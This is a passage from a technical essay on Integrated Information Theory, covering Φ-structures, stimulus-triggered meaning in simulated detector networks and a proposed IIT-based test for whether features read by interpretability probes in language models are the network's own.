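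All the distinctions and relations of a complex make up its Φ-structure. Their φ values add up to Φ, which IIT identifies with the quantity of experience. For the pair, Φ is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

One distinction and all the relations that involve it form a Φ-fold. Mayner and colleagues divide Φ among the folds by splitting each relation equally between the distinctions it binds:

Φ_d = φ_d + sum of ( φ_r / number of distinctions in the relation )

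Each fold of the copying pair contributes 2. The theory holds that larger folds correspond to contents of experience. According to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, an active neuron in a brain area that responds to faces contributes the distinctions it specifies, alone or with other neurons, and the relations of those distinctions. Its contribution to meaning therefore depends on the rest of the complex.

### The example of space

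The copying pair is too small to show what a meaning would look like. The theory's best-developed example is the experience of space, which Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose partly because it may be easier to examine by introspection than color or pain. They argue that a visual scene feels extended because it consists of countless spots, small and large, that stand in certain relations to one another. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* lists four:

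- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Connection: every spot partly overlaps some other spots.
- Fusion: connected spots join to make larger ones.
- Inclusion: every spot contains other spots and lies within others.

IIT researchers look for a system whose distinctions overlap in the same way. Barrett and colleagues explain that in a grid where each unit influences its neighbors, dividing a group of adjacent units always cuts a direct connection, so each such group contributes to the structure. These groups are the spots, whereas a group with a gap in it can be divided there without loss, so it contributes nothing as a group.

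In a preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) illustrate the principle with three units, a, b and c. Suppose a system specifies effects over each unit alone and over all three together. Only three relations bind these effects, one between each unit and the whole, and nothing puts the units in order. If the system also specifies effects over ab and bc, but not ac, there are 17 relations. ab includes a and b, and it connects with bc at b. a and c are linked only through b, so b lies between them in the structure.

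On a two-dimensional grid, the same pattern extends to a very large number of overlapping groups. According to IIT, being in a certain place means having a certain position within this web of overlaps.

*Of maps and grids* distinguishes this kind of meaning from successful function. It describes a "grid" system and a "map" system that both represent the position of a bright dot on the retina and direct the eyes toward it. The tuning of the units explains how both systems do this, but not why a person also sees the dot at a particular place in an extended visual field. IIT's explanation depends on the connections among the units. If the units of a map had no influence on one another, they would form no larger spots, and therefore no extended space, even if a decoder could read the dot's position from the map as accurately as from a grid.

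Barrett and colleagues consider this account of space a notable achievement that no other major theory of consciousness has matched. It also doesn't require computing Φ, since the connections in such a simple grid show which groups count. But its support comes from a resemblance between the grid's causal structure and a description of how space feels. Someone who described that feeling differently would need a different structure, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that a grid experiences anything.

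The example is also very different from nouns. Barrett and colleagues mention a similar account of the flow of time, based on a chain of units connected in one direction, and ongoing work on colors and hierarchies of concepts. IIT currently has no detailed account of what structure would correspond to a grammatical category.

### Comparison with Shannon information

The information that a probe measures comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compare it with integrated information point by point:

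- **Correlational or causal.** If one unit drives two others, those two carry Shannon information about each other. Integrated information requires them to affect each other, as interventions would show.
- **Extrinsic or intrinsic.** An observer can measure Shannon information between any source and any target, such as sentences and layer 30 of Llama. Integrated information concerns only the power of a system over itself.
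- **Generic or specific.** Shannon's measure averages over many possible states. Integrated information belongs to the state that the system is in now.
- **Additive or definite.** Place two copying pairs next to each other without connecting them. If all states are equally likely, the present state of each pair carries 2 bits about its next state, and the total is 4 bits. But φ_s for the four units together is zero, because separating the pairs costs nothing. Adding units never reduces Shannon information, whereas φ_s has its maximum at a definite set of units.
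- **Holistic or structured.** In Shannon's theory, overlaps between parts are redundancy, which an efficient code removes. In IIT they are relations, and without them the grid would have no spatial meaning.

A noun probe fits Shannon's account of information in every respect, and the researcher chooses the layer, the units and the label. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi see in IIT a recipe for decoding that would remove most of these choices. The search for the complex fixes the units, the maximum of φ_s fixes the grain, and unfolding the Φ-structure gives the content. They acknowledge that nobody can carry out the full procedure for a large system, because there are too many subsets, cuts and scales to check. Even if someone could, the result would be a structure of overlaps without any words attached, and the researcher would still have to find out which part of it, if any, corresponds to "noun".

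### Which steps follow from the axioms?

If researchers' choices determined the result of this procedure, meaning would still depend on an observer, who would choose the formula instead of the label. So it matters how much of the procedure follows from IIT's axioms. Albantakis and colleagues regard the axioms as beyond doubt. For instance, nobody can coherently doubt that they are having an experience, since doubting is itself an experience. Barrett and colleagues are less sure about the exclusion axiom, which they call a reasonable assumption that is not obvious from introspection.

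The postulates don't follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues describe them as an "inference to a good explanation" that also assumes, among other things, a world independent of experience. They then rely on two principles that are not axioms. They use the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most", to select the specified cause and effect, the complex and the grain. They use the principle of minimal existence, that nothing exists more than the least it exists, to select the weakest cut and the smaller of the cause and effect values. One can accept that every experience is a unified whole without accepting either principle.

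The formulas involve further choices. Intrinsic information is the only kind of measure that satisfies three conditions, but IIT's developers selected those conditions to match the postulates. As *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) describes, the previous version of the theory, IIT 3.0, used the "earth mover's distance", which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In a smaller change, the preprint of IIT 4.0 held background units fixed in their current state, while the published version averages over their possible earlier states. In the three-unit example, φ_s for a alone went from 0.06 to 0.04.

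The copying pair shows how much such a change can matter. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue that a fully deterministic system can't make a difference to itself, because its current state leaves only one possible outcome. They therefore require "intrinsic differentiation", which on the effect side is

i_diff = −log₂ p(x | s)

and they don't allow φ_s to exceed it. For the copying pair, p(x | s) is 1, so the intrinsic differentiation is zero and φ_s falls from 2 to 0. If each unit copied the other correctly 90% of the time, the 2023 formula would give 1.37 ibits and the new one 0.30.

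The revision only adds an upper limit, so it can't raise any system's φ_s, but it can change which system has the highest φ_s. In an example from earlier work, two noisy units had a higher φ_s when treated as one larger unit than when treated separately. Under the new formula, this is true only if the noise parameter is above 0.096. The original example used 0.05, so the revision reverses the result. It therefore also changes the grain, one of the things the recipe was supposed to settle without an observer. IIT's general requirements, such as mutual influence and irreducibility, have stayed the same through these revisions, but which units have meaning under the theory, and at what scale, still depends on the version of the formula.

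## How does the theory separate a stimulus from the meaning it triggers?

The Φ-structure of a complex depends only on its connections and its current state. But most of what people experience while awake is related to what is in front of them, so IIT must also explain what a stimulus contributes. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi measure how far the stimulus caused the current state of each group of units, then calculate how much of the Φ-structure the stimulus triggered. These measurements trace the causes of a state and don't affect its meaning.

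### The triggering coefficient

Take a group of units within the complex, in its current state m, and a stimulus x from a moment earlier. Let p be the probability of m when a researcher imposes x, and let q be the average probability of m over all possible stimuli, equally weighted. The "connectedness" of the group to the stimulus is

c(x, m) = log₂(p / q)

If x makes m less likely than average, c counts as zero. Since p is at most 1, c is at most log₂(1/q), and dividing by this maximum gives the triggering coefficient:

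t(x, m) = c(x, m) / log₂(1/q)

The coefficient is 0 if the stimulus does nothing to bring about the state, and 1 if the state always follows the stimulus.

In the main example, a stimulus switches on a unit called M, with a connectedness of 0.994 bits and a triggering coefficient of 0.830. Dividing the first by the second gives the maximum connectedness, about 1.20 bits. These values imply that M is on about 44% of the time when stimuli are random (q) and about 87% of the time after this stimulus (p).

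Dividing by the maximum makes groups of different sizes comparable. If eight units exactly copy a stimulus of eight on-or-off elements, their connectedness to it is 8 bits. A single unit that reliably comes on after half of all stimuli has a connectedness of 1 bit to each of those stimuli. The coefficient is 1 in both cases because the stimulus fully determined the state.

A high coefficient isn't evidence that a unit detects anything in particular. In the second case, the single unit has a coefficient of 1 for 128 of the 256 stimuli that eight elements allow. Mayner, Juel and Tononi considered versions of the formula that would give a higher value to a unit that responds to only one stimulus. They decided against them because they wanted to know whether the stimulus that was present caused the state that occurred, even if other stimuli would have caused it too.

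The researcher also chooses the delay between stimulus and state, and the recommended delay is the one at which the stimulus has the most effect. IIT is meant to define meaning without such decisions by an observer, but this one doesn't undermine the theory because the state's meaning doesn't depend on the coefficient.

### How much of the meaning did the stimulus trigger?

The "perception value" of a distinction is its φ_d multiplied by the triggering coefficient of the units that specify it. For a relation, it is φ_r multiplied by the average coefficient of the distinctions that the relation binds. Adding up all these values gives the perceptual richness, which can also be written in terms of Φ-folds:

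perceptual richness = sum of ( t × Φ_d ) over all distinctions

In the copying pair from the previous section, each Φ-fold contributes 2, so the total Φ is 4. If the pair had a sensory interface, and a stimulus triggered A's state with a coefficient of 0.8 and B's with a coefficient of 0.3, the perceptual richness would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.2. The other 1.8 would still be part of the experience, but the stimulus wouldn't account for it.

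In a vivid dream, Φ is high and the coefficients are close to zero. In deep slow-wave sleep, sounds can still evoke responses in many brain areas, but the sleeper experiences almost nothing. According to IIT, the units then support hardly any Φ-structure for a stimulus to trigger. Even when someone is awake, a stimulus can strongly drive units outside the complex, but those units add nothing to the meaning.

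*Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory* (Negro, 2023) applies this last possibility to an experiment by Henson and colleagues. Participants judged whether a face was familiar. They answered faster if the same face had flashed just before, even though another image masked it and they did not report seeing it. The standard explanation is that some neurons represented the hidden face. Negro replies that these neurons may have been outside the complex at that moment, in which case their activity had the content "face" only for an outside observer who connected it with the participants' behavior.

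The reply is consistent, but the speed-up came from repeating the same face, so any explanation has to include something specific to that face that persisted in the brain. Anyone who doesn't call this "content" will need another word for it.

### Two networks with different detectors

To show the measures at work, Mayner, Juel and Tononi simulated two small networks, B1 and B2. Both have 13 units that are either on (1) or off (0), in three levels:

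- Eight units in a row, A to H, mostly copy a stimulus of eight elements.
- Four detectors, I to L, each receive input from five neighboring units in that row.
- One unit, M, comes on when at least one detector is on, wherever in the row the pattern lies.

The networks differ only in the patterns that switch on their detectors. B1 detects "segments" of two or three adjacent active units. B2 detects "centered odd" patterns, in which an odd number of units in the middle are active.

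| Pattern across five units | Detector in B1 | Detector in B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | on | on |
| 01100 | on | off |
| 00110 | on | off |
| 00100 | off | on |
| The other 28 patterns | off | off |

The detectors are slightly noisy, so input from below switches a detector on with probability 0.99 for its preferred patterns and 0.01 for the rest. M also connects back to the lower levels, neighbors in the row influence each other, and every unit influences itself. Without such loops, φ_s would be zero and neither network could have meaning by IIT's standards. The loops reinforce whatever state the stimulus produced, most strongly between two units that are both on. Mayner, Juel and Tononi compare this to short-term changes in the strength of connections in the brain.

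They first disconnected B1 from its inputs, as if it were dreaming, and turned every unit off. They found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44. A silent network can have this much structure because the analysis counts what units could do as well as what they are doing. Negro makes the same point about silent neurons in the brain, which can contribute to an experience as long as they can still make a difference.

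These figures cover only part of the structure, because even 13 units form 8,191 possible groups, too many to analyze in full. Mayner, Juel and Tononi analyzed single units, runs of neighbors in the bottom row, groups of detectors, and groups of up to three units from different levels. They chose these groups partly because earlier work on IIT suggested that they would account for the experience of space and objects, so the sample favors the kinds of structure that the theory predicts. They also left out relations among more than three distinctions.

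They also assumed that the 13 units were irreducible and did not search for the complex. Under IIT, only a complex has meaning of its own, so their conclusions about the meaning of B1's states hold only if this assumption is correct.

Φ also depends on design details. Mayner's 2023 dissertation, *Integrated Information Theory*, contains an earlier network of the same shape whose detectors responded only to 01110 and whose other rules differed somewhat. With all units off, it had 80 distinctions, 21,127 relations and a Φ of 106.74, about a quarter of the later network's Φ. M's triggering coefficient for the same stimulus was 0.404, less than half its value in B1. By the calculation used above, that stimulus raised the probability of M being on from about 0.30 to 0.48.

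In B1, the researchers reconnected the inputs and presented the stimulus 01110011. Units A to H copied it. The first five elements form the pattern 01110, so detector I turned on, and M with it, while the other three detectors stayed off. Φ was higher than in the silent state. The Φ-fold of I contributed 8.88, compared with 1.01 for the inactive detector J. Nearly all of I's contribution, 8.79, came from relations. Many other groups of units have their effect on I, and these effects overlap with I's effect on itself. In the theory's terms, detector I therefore adds to the meaning almost entirely through how it is bound to the rest of the network.

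### The same activity with two meanings

The stimulus 00100000 switches on I and M in B2 but not in B1, a difference that would show up in any recording of the activity. It also has a higher perceptual richness in B2.

The more important case is a stimulus that contains 01110, which both sets of detectors prefer. All 13 units settle into the same state in B1 as in B2, so a probe reading their activations would receive identical input from the two networks. Yet the Φ-structures differ, especially in the Φ-folds of I and M. According to Mayner, Juel and Tononi, B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment and not as a centered odd pattern, and B2 does the reverse. They use this case to illustrate the claim that activity has no meaning apart from the connections.

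The difference comes from the transition probability matrix, which covers every state the network could be in. The detectors of B1 and B2 would respond differently to 01100, 00110 and 00100. None of these patterns is present when the detector receives 01110, but they all affect how strongly its on state specifies a particular cause.

A simplified calculation shows how. Ignore the loops, and apply the formula for intrinsic cause information from the previous section to a detector that is on and the earlier pattern 01110 across its five inputs. In B1, 01110 is one of three patterns that reliably switch the detector on. If all 32 patterns were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was the cause is 0.99/3.26, or 0.30. The detector would be on 10.2% of the time overall, so the intrinsic cause information is

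0.30 × log₂(0.99/0.102) ≈ 1.00 ibit

In B2 only two patterns reliably switch the detector on. The probability of 01110 is then 0.43, the detector would be on 7.1% of the time, and the result is

0.43 × log₂(0.99/0.071) ≈ 1.65 ibits

So the same active detector, with the same input, specifies the same possible cause more strongly in B2 than in B1. The full analysis adds the loops, also considers smaller sets of units when finding the most irreducible cause, and traces the consequences through thousands of relations.

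The analysis takes the whole transition probability matrix as its input, and the two networks have different matrices, so it is unsurprising that their structures differ. The simulation works out a consequence of the theory and isn't evidence that the theory is true. The consequence is still substantial, because IIT ties the meaning of a state to what the units would do in situations that are not occurring, and that is a fact about the network whether or not anyone has labeled it.

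Mayner, Juel and Tononi named the meanings "segment" and "centered odd" based on the patterns they had built the detectors to prefer. The Φ-structures show that the two states differ in meaning, but the experiment doesn't test whether someone with only the structures could work out that one of them meant "segment".

### Meaning without reference

If connections alone fix the meaning of a state, it shouldn't matter what in the world produced the stimulus. Mayner, Juel and Tononi placed B1 in three environments to illustrate this:

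- In the first, one process produces segments of three active elements and another produces segments of two, with a little background noise.
- In the second, both processes produce segments of two. Occasionally these overlap and look like a segment of three.
- In the third, every element is random, and a segment of three sometimes appears by chance.

When the three environments produce the same stimulus, B1 enters the same state and has the same Φ-structure, including the triggered part. Only the first environment contains something that makes segments of three, so the percept has something to refer to only there. In the second, the percept is what the researchers call a "trick of the light", and in the third, there is no causal feature behind it. B1 would perceive even pure noise as spread out in space, because its bottom row has the connections that IIT associates with spatial experience.

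They conclude that intrinsic meanings need not refer to anything in the environment, and that some may be "idiosyncratic, arbitrary categorizations". They add that even a meaning that does relate to the world, such as beauty, may correspond to a very mixed collection of things.

This makes mistakes hard to describe. One of Harding's conditions for representation was that a state must be able to misrepresent, as when BERT wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. A segment percept in the second environment is not a misrepresentation in that sense, because the state means exactly what it would mean if a real segment of three had caused it. The percept fits the environment badly, but the bad fit isn't part of its meaning. Mayner, Juel and Tononi suggest that an animal able to explore its surroundings could tell two overlapping segments from a true segment of three, and eventually do without its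 detector for segments of three.

According to Negro, IIT explains what a mental state is about by the structure of the experience, whereas most theories of content appeal to the state's causes in the world, how other parts of the system use it, or the inferences it supports. This makes IIT a form of "phenomenal intentionality theory", the view that consciousness comes first and content depends on it. On this reading, a system with no history of evolution or learning could have the same contents as a brain. Negro concludes that, for IIT, reference to objects in the world is not genuine meaning, and that its structures at best "quasi-refer" to those objects.

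IIT's developers seem to have moved in this direction gradually. In the dissertation, an experience that a stimulus causes "can thus be said to refer to it". The later paper drops that claim and adds the three environments, which show that a stimulus can trigger a percept that refers to nothing beyond itself.

IIT does not guarantee that a network's own meanings, if it has any, are sensible categories such as "noun", or that the labels imposed by probes are arbitrary. A category could belong to the network even if no linguist would recognize it, and whether it is useful for describing English is a separate question.

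### Matching a network to an environment

Mayner, Juel and Tononi call that separate matter "matching". They reason that if a network's connections have adapted to an environment, typical stimuli from that environment should trigger more meaning, and more varied meaning, than random stimuli.

The "perceptual differentiation" D_p of a sequence of stimuli is the sum of the perception values of all the distinctions and relations in the Φ-structures it triggers. Each distinction or relation counts once, at the highest value it reached. If two stimuli each trigger structures whose values add up to 10, and 6 of that comes from components they share, D_p is 14 rather than 20. D_p should be high for a film full of different objects. It should be low for television static, because viewers have much the same experience from one frame to the next even though the pixels change completely.

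Matching compares the environment with pure noise:

matching = max over a < b of E[ D_p(environment, a to b) − D_p(noise, a to b) ]

Here E is the average over many trials, and a and b mark the start and end of a stretch of the sequence. Without the maximum over stretches, the real environment would lose its advantage, because a long enough run of random stimuli would eventually include every possible stimulus and trigger everything the network can perceive.

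To test the measure, the researchers exposed both networks to the first environment described above, which is rich in segments, and to a second one rich in centered odd patterns. Both environments produced segments of three at the same rate, but the first also produced segments of two, while the second produced single points. Over 32 trials of four stimuli, B1 matched the segment environment better than B2 did, and B2 matched the other environment better. The interaction between network and environment was significant (F(1,124) = 20.23, p < 0.001), but neither had a significant effect by itself.

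The researchers wired each set of detectors for one of these environments, so the test confirms that the measure behaves as intended. Neither network learned anything, but Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe how a brain might come to match its surroundings. While an animal is awake, correlated inputs strengthen some connections, so that correlations in the world turn into causal powers within the brain. During sleep, activity that the brain generates by itself weakens connections overall, and over many cycles the connections that reflect real features of the environment survive better than those that reflect coincidences. B1 and B2 can't show whether a network that acquires its detectors by some other kind of training would end up with high matching.

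Matching is also a single number for a whole network in a whole environment, so a high value doesn't indicate which Φ-fold goes with which feature of the world. Mayner, Juel and Tononi propose narrowing this down by scrambling the stimuli. For example, one could shuffle a text's paragraphs, then its sentences, words and finally letters, and measure how much perceptual differentiation the reader loses at each step. This could show that word order matters to the reader, but it would fall far short of showing that the reader has a category of nouns.

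For computers, they mention an extrinsic counterpart. One could measure the mutual information between a machine's inputs and its hidden units, and call an environment extrinsically meaningful if that information is high. This is close to what probes already estimate, and it would not settle whether the categories are the network's own or imposed by the probe.

### An approximation from brain activity

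IIT researchers can't calculate matching for a real brain, but they can roughly approximate perceptual differentiation by recording neural activity and measuring how varied it is over time. They don't need to know what the stimulus was. Earlier studies in people, using brain scans and scalp electrodes, found more varied activity during meaningful films than during meaningless ones.

Mayner, Marshall and colleagues compared this measure directly with decoding in *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* (2022). They recorded neurons in three depth ranges of five visual areas while nine mice watched 30-second films. Some films showed natural scenes, and others were scrambled versions with similar low-level statistics but nothing recognizable in them. A decoder could distinguish natural from scrambled films using the activity of most of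 these populations. But natural films evoked more varied activity than scrambled ones only in the upper layers of two areas.

The dissertation suggests that the variety of the activity, unlike decodability, may indicate where the brain uses the information. The evidence is weak because the overall effect was fairly small and mice cannot report what a film meant to them.

The sharp difference between areas also did not reappear in a follow-up. Gandhi, Mayner and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of neurophysiological differentiation across mouse visual brain areas and timescales*, recorded individual spikes with electrodes and found more varied activity for natural than for artificial stimuli in most visual areas. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the follow-up used different artificial stimuli. In a second experiment, mice had to notice when an image changed. Activity across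 the visual cortex as a whole was more varied when they noticed the change than when they missed it, although the difference was not significant in any single area. This ties the measure a little more closely to perception, because the animals' behavior gave some indication of what they had seen.

Even so, the substitute uses only activity, so it leaves out the feature that distinguished B1 from B2. It would give both networks the same score for stimuli that put them into the same states. Mayner, Juel and Tononi defend it by arguing that activity determines the Φ-structure once the units, their grain and their mechanisms are fixed. It is reasonable to assume these are fixed for one mouse watching several films, but the assumption fails when comparing networks with different connections.

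## What test for probed features does the theory imply, and how does it perform?

IIT's developers have not written a test for probed features, but their definitions supply most of the parts. Suppose a probe reads a label, such as "noun", from some set of units. A test built from those definitions would accept the label as the system's own only if it meets three conditions:

- (i) Membership: the units lie inside a complex.
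- (ii) Distinction: in their current state, the units jointly specify a cause and an effect within that complex. These must not reduce to the causes and effects of smaller groups, and they must agree with those of the complex as a whole.
- (iii) Fit: the label matches the Φ-fold of that distinction.

The membership and distinction requirements come directly from the theory. The fit requirement is an addition, because IIT describes the meaning of a state as a structure, whereas a probe labels the state with a word. For a word to pass, all the states that a probe labels with it would also need similar Φ-folds.

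### A unit that copies and a unit that acts

Suppose two units, A and B, copy each other correctly 90% of the time. Their φ_s is above zero under both the 2023 formula and the 2025 revision, so they form a complex. Now suppose we add an input X, an output O, and two units, C and D, that never make errors. C copies X and sends nothing on. D copies A, and O copies D.

| Unit | What a probe can read from it | Does flipping it change the output? | Member of the complex? |
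|---|---|---|---|
| A | B's previous state, 90% accuracy | Yes, through D | Yes |
| C | X's previous state, 100% accuracy | No | No |
| D | A's previous state, 100% accuracy | Yes | No |

Of these units, only the one with the lowest probe accuracy passes. C fails because it sends no signal to other units. An ordinary intervention gives the same result, since flipping C changes nothing else.

D is the more troubling case. Flipping D always flips the output, so an engineer would cite D to explain why O turned on. But D sends nothing back to A or B, so the φ_s of the three units together is zero, and the test rejects D. This makes sense if the aim is to find what a state means for the complex, but it excludes the kind of feature people look for when they want to explain what a network does.

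A connection from D back to B would not be enough to include D in the complex. The larger set would also need a higher φ_s than A and B have by themselves. Albantakis and colleagues give an example of six interacting units that are integrated as a whole, but four of them form a slightly more integrated group. The other two are excluded and form a weak complex of their own. A feature in those two units could then belong to a complex in the network but not to the main one, so "the network's own" is ambiguous unless we specify which complex we mean.

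A label can also meet the membership requirement but fail the distinction requirement. Units A and B both lie in the complex, and a probe that reads them together can detect perfectly whether both are on. But, as with the noiseless pair, the two units together add no distinction of their own. Under the test, "A is on" and "B is on" can each be the system's own representation, while "both are on" is only the observer's summary.

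### A silent unit and a renamed label

Researchers usually name a unit after the inputs that activate it, so they can say little about a unit that is off. In IIT, a unit that is off can count as much as one that is on. Albantakis and colleagues analyzed a complex of five units with 21 distinctions, 4,760 relations and a Φ of 10.79. When they switched one unit from on to off, the number of distinctions hardly changed, and Φ went up because there were more relations. When they instead fixed the same unit permanently off, so that it could no longer respond to anything, the complex shrank to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31.

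A recording of activity at that moment would be the same in both cases, with one unit off, but only the unit that could have been on passes the membership condition. A probe can't detect this difference unless someone tries other inputs or intervenes.

Suppose a researcher swaps the words "noun" and "verb" throughout a probe's training and test data. The probe learns the same boundary under new names, and its accuracy stays the same. Shannon information doesn't change either, because it depends on the probabilities of symbols and not on which symbol is which. The Φ-structure also stays the same, because its calculation doesn't use the labels. So the theory has no advantage over probing here. The first two conditions give the same result whatever the label is, so only the fit condition can test the label itself.

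### Telling two detectors apart

The detectors in the simulated networks B1 and B2 allow a comparison between the test and ordinary recording. B1's detector was built for "segments" and B2's for "centered odd" patterns. Without the noise and the loops, each detector is a rule that gives "on" or "off" for each of the 32 patterns across five units. The two rules disagree on three patterns. Only B1's detector switches on for 01100 and 00110, and only B2's switches on for 00100.

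Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the other 29 patterns. Both detectors come on for 01110 and stay off for the remaining 28. The labels "segment" and "centered odd" are likewise both true of 01110 and false of those 28, so a probe for either label scores 100% on either detector. Each of the three missing patterns could have the label or lack it, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different labels fit the training data perfectly.

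With all 32 patterns, the scores separate:

| Label | B1's detector | B2's detector | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 32 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Centered odd | 29 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

B2's detector is no better at identifying segments than always answering "no". Noise hardly matters, because even if a detector gives its expected response with probability 0.99, a single presentation of 00100 favors one network over the other by 99 to 1.

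The probe must read only the detector. If it could also read the five units below, which carry the whole pattern, a flexible probe could compute either label itself in either network.

A researcher can try every pattern of five on-or-off units, but 50 units have about 10¹⁵ patterns, so it is more practical to look for inputs on which the rival labels disagree. For example, "noun" and "word that can end a phrase that began with *the*" disagree on "the poor", where an adjective ends the phrase.

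### What does the Φ-structure add?

None of this required computing Φ. When B1 and B2 are in the same state, their Φ-structures differ only because their transition probability matrices differ, and anyone can find that difference by imposing states and recording which states follow. Even the simplified calculation in the previous section used only the detectors' responses to the 32 patterns.

The theory adds the claim that the two states already differ in meaning while both networks receive 01110. Someone could accept every recording and still deny this, because the recordings show only that the detectors would respond differently to some other input.

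IIT can also distinguish systems that do the same thing. Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that open a gate after eight coins. Each has three on-or-off units and goes through the same eight states in the same order. After the first coin, the units are on, off and off in every device. A linear probe for "exactly one coin so far" would work perfectly on all three, because the eight states are the corners of a cube and a plane can separate any corner from the other seven. In that state, however, Φ is 21.01 in one device and 3.64 in another. The third device is not a complex, because one unit influences the other two but neither of them influences it.

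In that last device, the label "one coin" fails on membership because it spans two small complexes, although the state plays the same role in opening the gate. The theory therefore makes a distinction that neither decoding nor behavior would reveal. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one already agrees that wiring matters to meaning even when everything the device does stays the same.

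### Units and directions

A probe reads a direction, which gives each unit a weight, but IIT assigns causes and effects to unweighted sets of units. At layer 30 of Llama, a probe for nouns and a probe for the letter "e" would normally both put some weight on all 4,096 numbers. If those numbers are the units, the two probes read the same set. In a given state, a set specifies at most one distinction, so the two labels either both pass the first two conditions or both fail them. The researcher could drop units with small weights, but would then have to choose a cutoff.

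Rotation makes the mismatch worse. Let h be the list of activations, w the probe's weights and R any rotation of the space. Then

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

so a rotated probe on rotated activations gives the same score for every input and has the same accuracy. But each rotated number is a mixture of the old ones, so the units are no longer the same.

A change of units can reverse IIT's verdict. Take the copying pair without noise, which has a φ_s of 2 under the 2023 formula. Describe it with two other on-or-off variables, P and Q, where P is the state of A, and Q is on whenever A and B differ. Each state of A and B corresponds to exactly one state of P and Q, so no information is lost. At every step A and B swap states, and swapping doesn't affect whether they differ, so Q depends only on its own past. Severing the influence of P on Q costs nothing because there is none, and φ_s is now 0. (This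 recoding isn't a rotation, but it shows the same problem in a system small enough to work out by hand.)

Under IIT, observers may not choose the units as they please. The analysis starts from the smallest units that someone can observe and manipulate independently, then picks the grain with the highest φ_s. In a language model, this rule favors some numbers over others. The 4,096 activations at layer 30 are a running total, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Engineers could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get the same text out. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units researchers call neurons. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would generally change what the network computes.

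IIT allows a unit to be a group of smaller units, but only if the group is itself irreducible. Units in the same layer of a feed-forward network don't influence one another, so a direction, which is a weighted sum of them, would not qualify. IIT also requires that units can be set independently. Peng and colleagues assume more features than the space has dimensions, so the features could not all be set independently.

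### The case for single neurons

If a model's features were its neurons, a label could apply to a single neuron, and much of this mismatch would disappear. For several years, the evidence seemed to rule that out. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron.

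Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be branches of one growing concept. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

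Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. The second choice is again up to the observer, since someone could argue that "iy" and "do it yourself" are two concepts without disputing any measurement.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the descriptions more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. From a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. These results are good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but a rival description that covers nearly the same passages would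 score nearly as well.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialized "expert" blocks on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. By IIT's standards, this doesn't show that the weakly active neurons are unimportant, because zeroing a neuron's output on one pass doesn't measure what it would do in other states.

Sparsity also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Large models may therefore use a smaller fraction of their neurons on each token but still be harder to describe, because more neurons are active.

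In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The need to change many neurons would not be a problem for IIT, since groups of units can specify distinctions of their own.

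Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, but usually recognized harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

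Peng and colleagues argue for directions instead. If their assumptions hold, any smaller set of directions that describes the activations exactly will need at least twice as many directions for some inputs as their set does. Their set would then be no more arbitrary than a list of neurons. The two positions may be compatible, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Neurons could therefore do the computing and pass on their results as directions.

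These findings make neurons much better candidates for units in the three-part test than they seemed in 2023. They don't show that any neuron lies in a complex or specifies an irreducible distinction, and none of these researchers set out to show that. The states would also need to be chosen carefully, because a neuron that plays different roles when strongly positive and strongly negative needs at least three states (those two and near zero), whereas the units in IIT's worked examples have two.

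### Matching a word to a structure

Even after the units are settled, the fit condition still has to be checked. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Researchers would therefore name the neuron differently depending on whether they looked at its inputs or its outputs.

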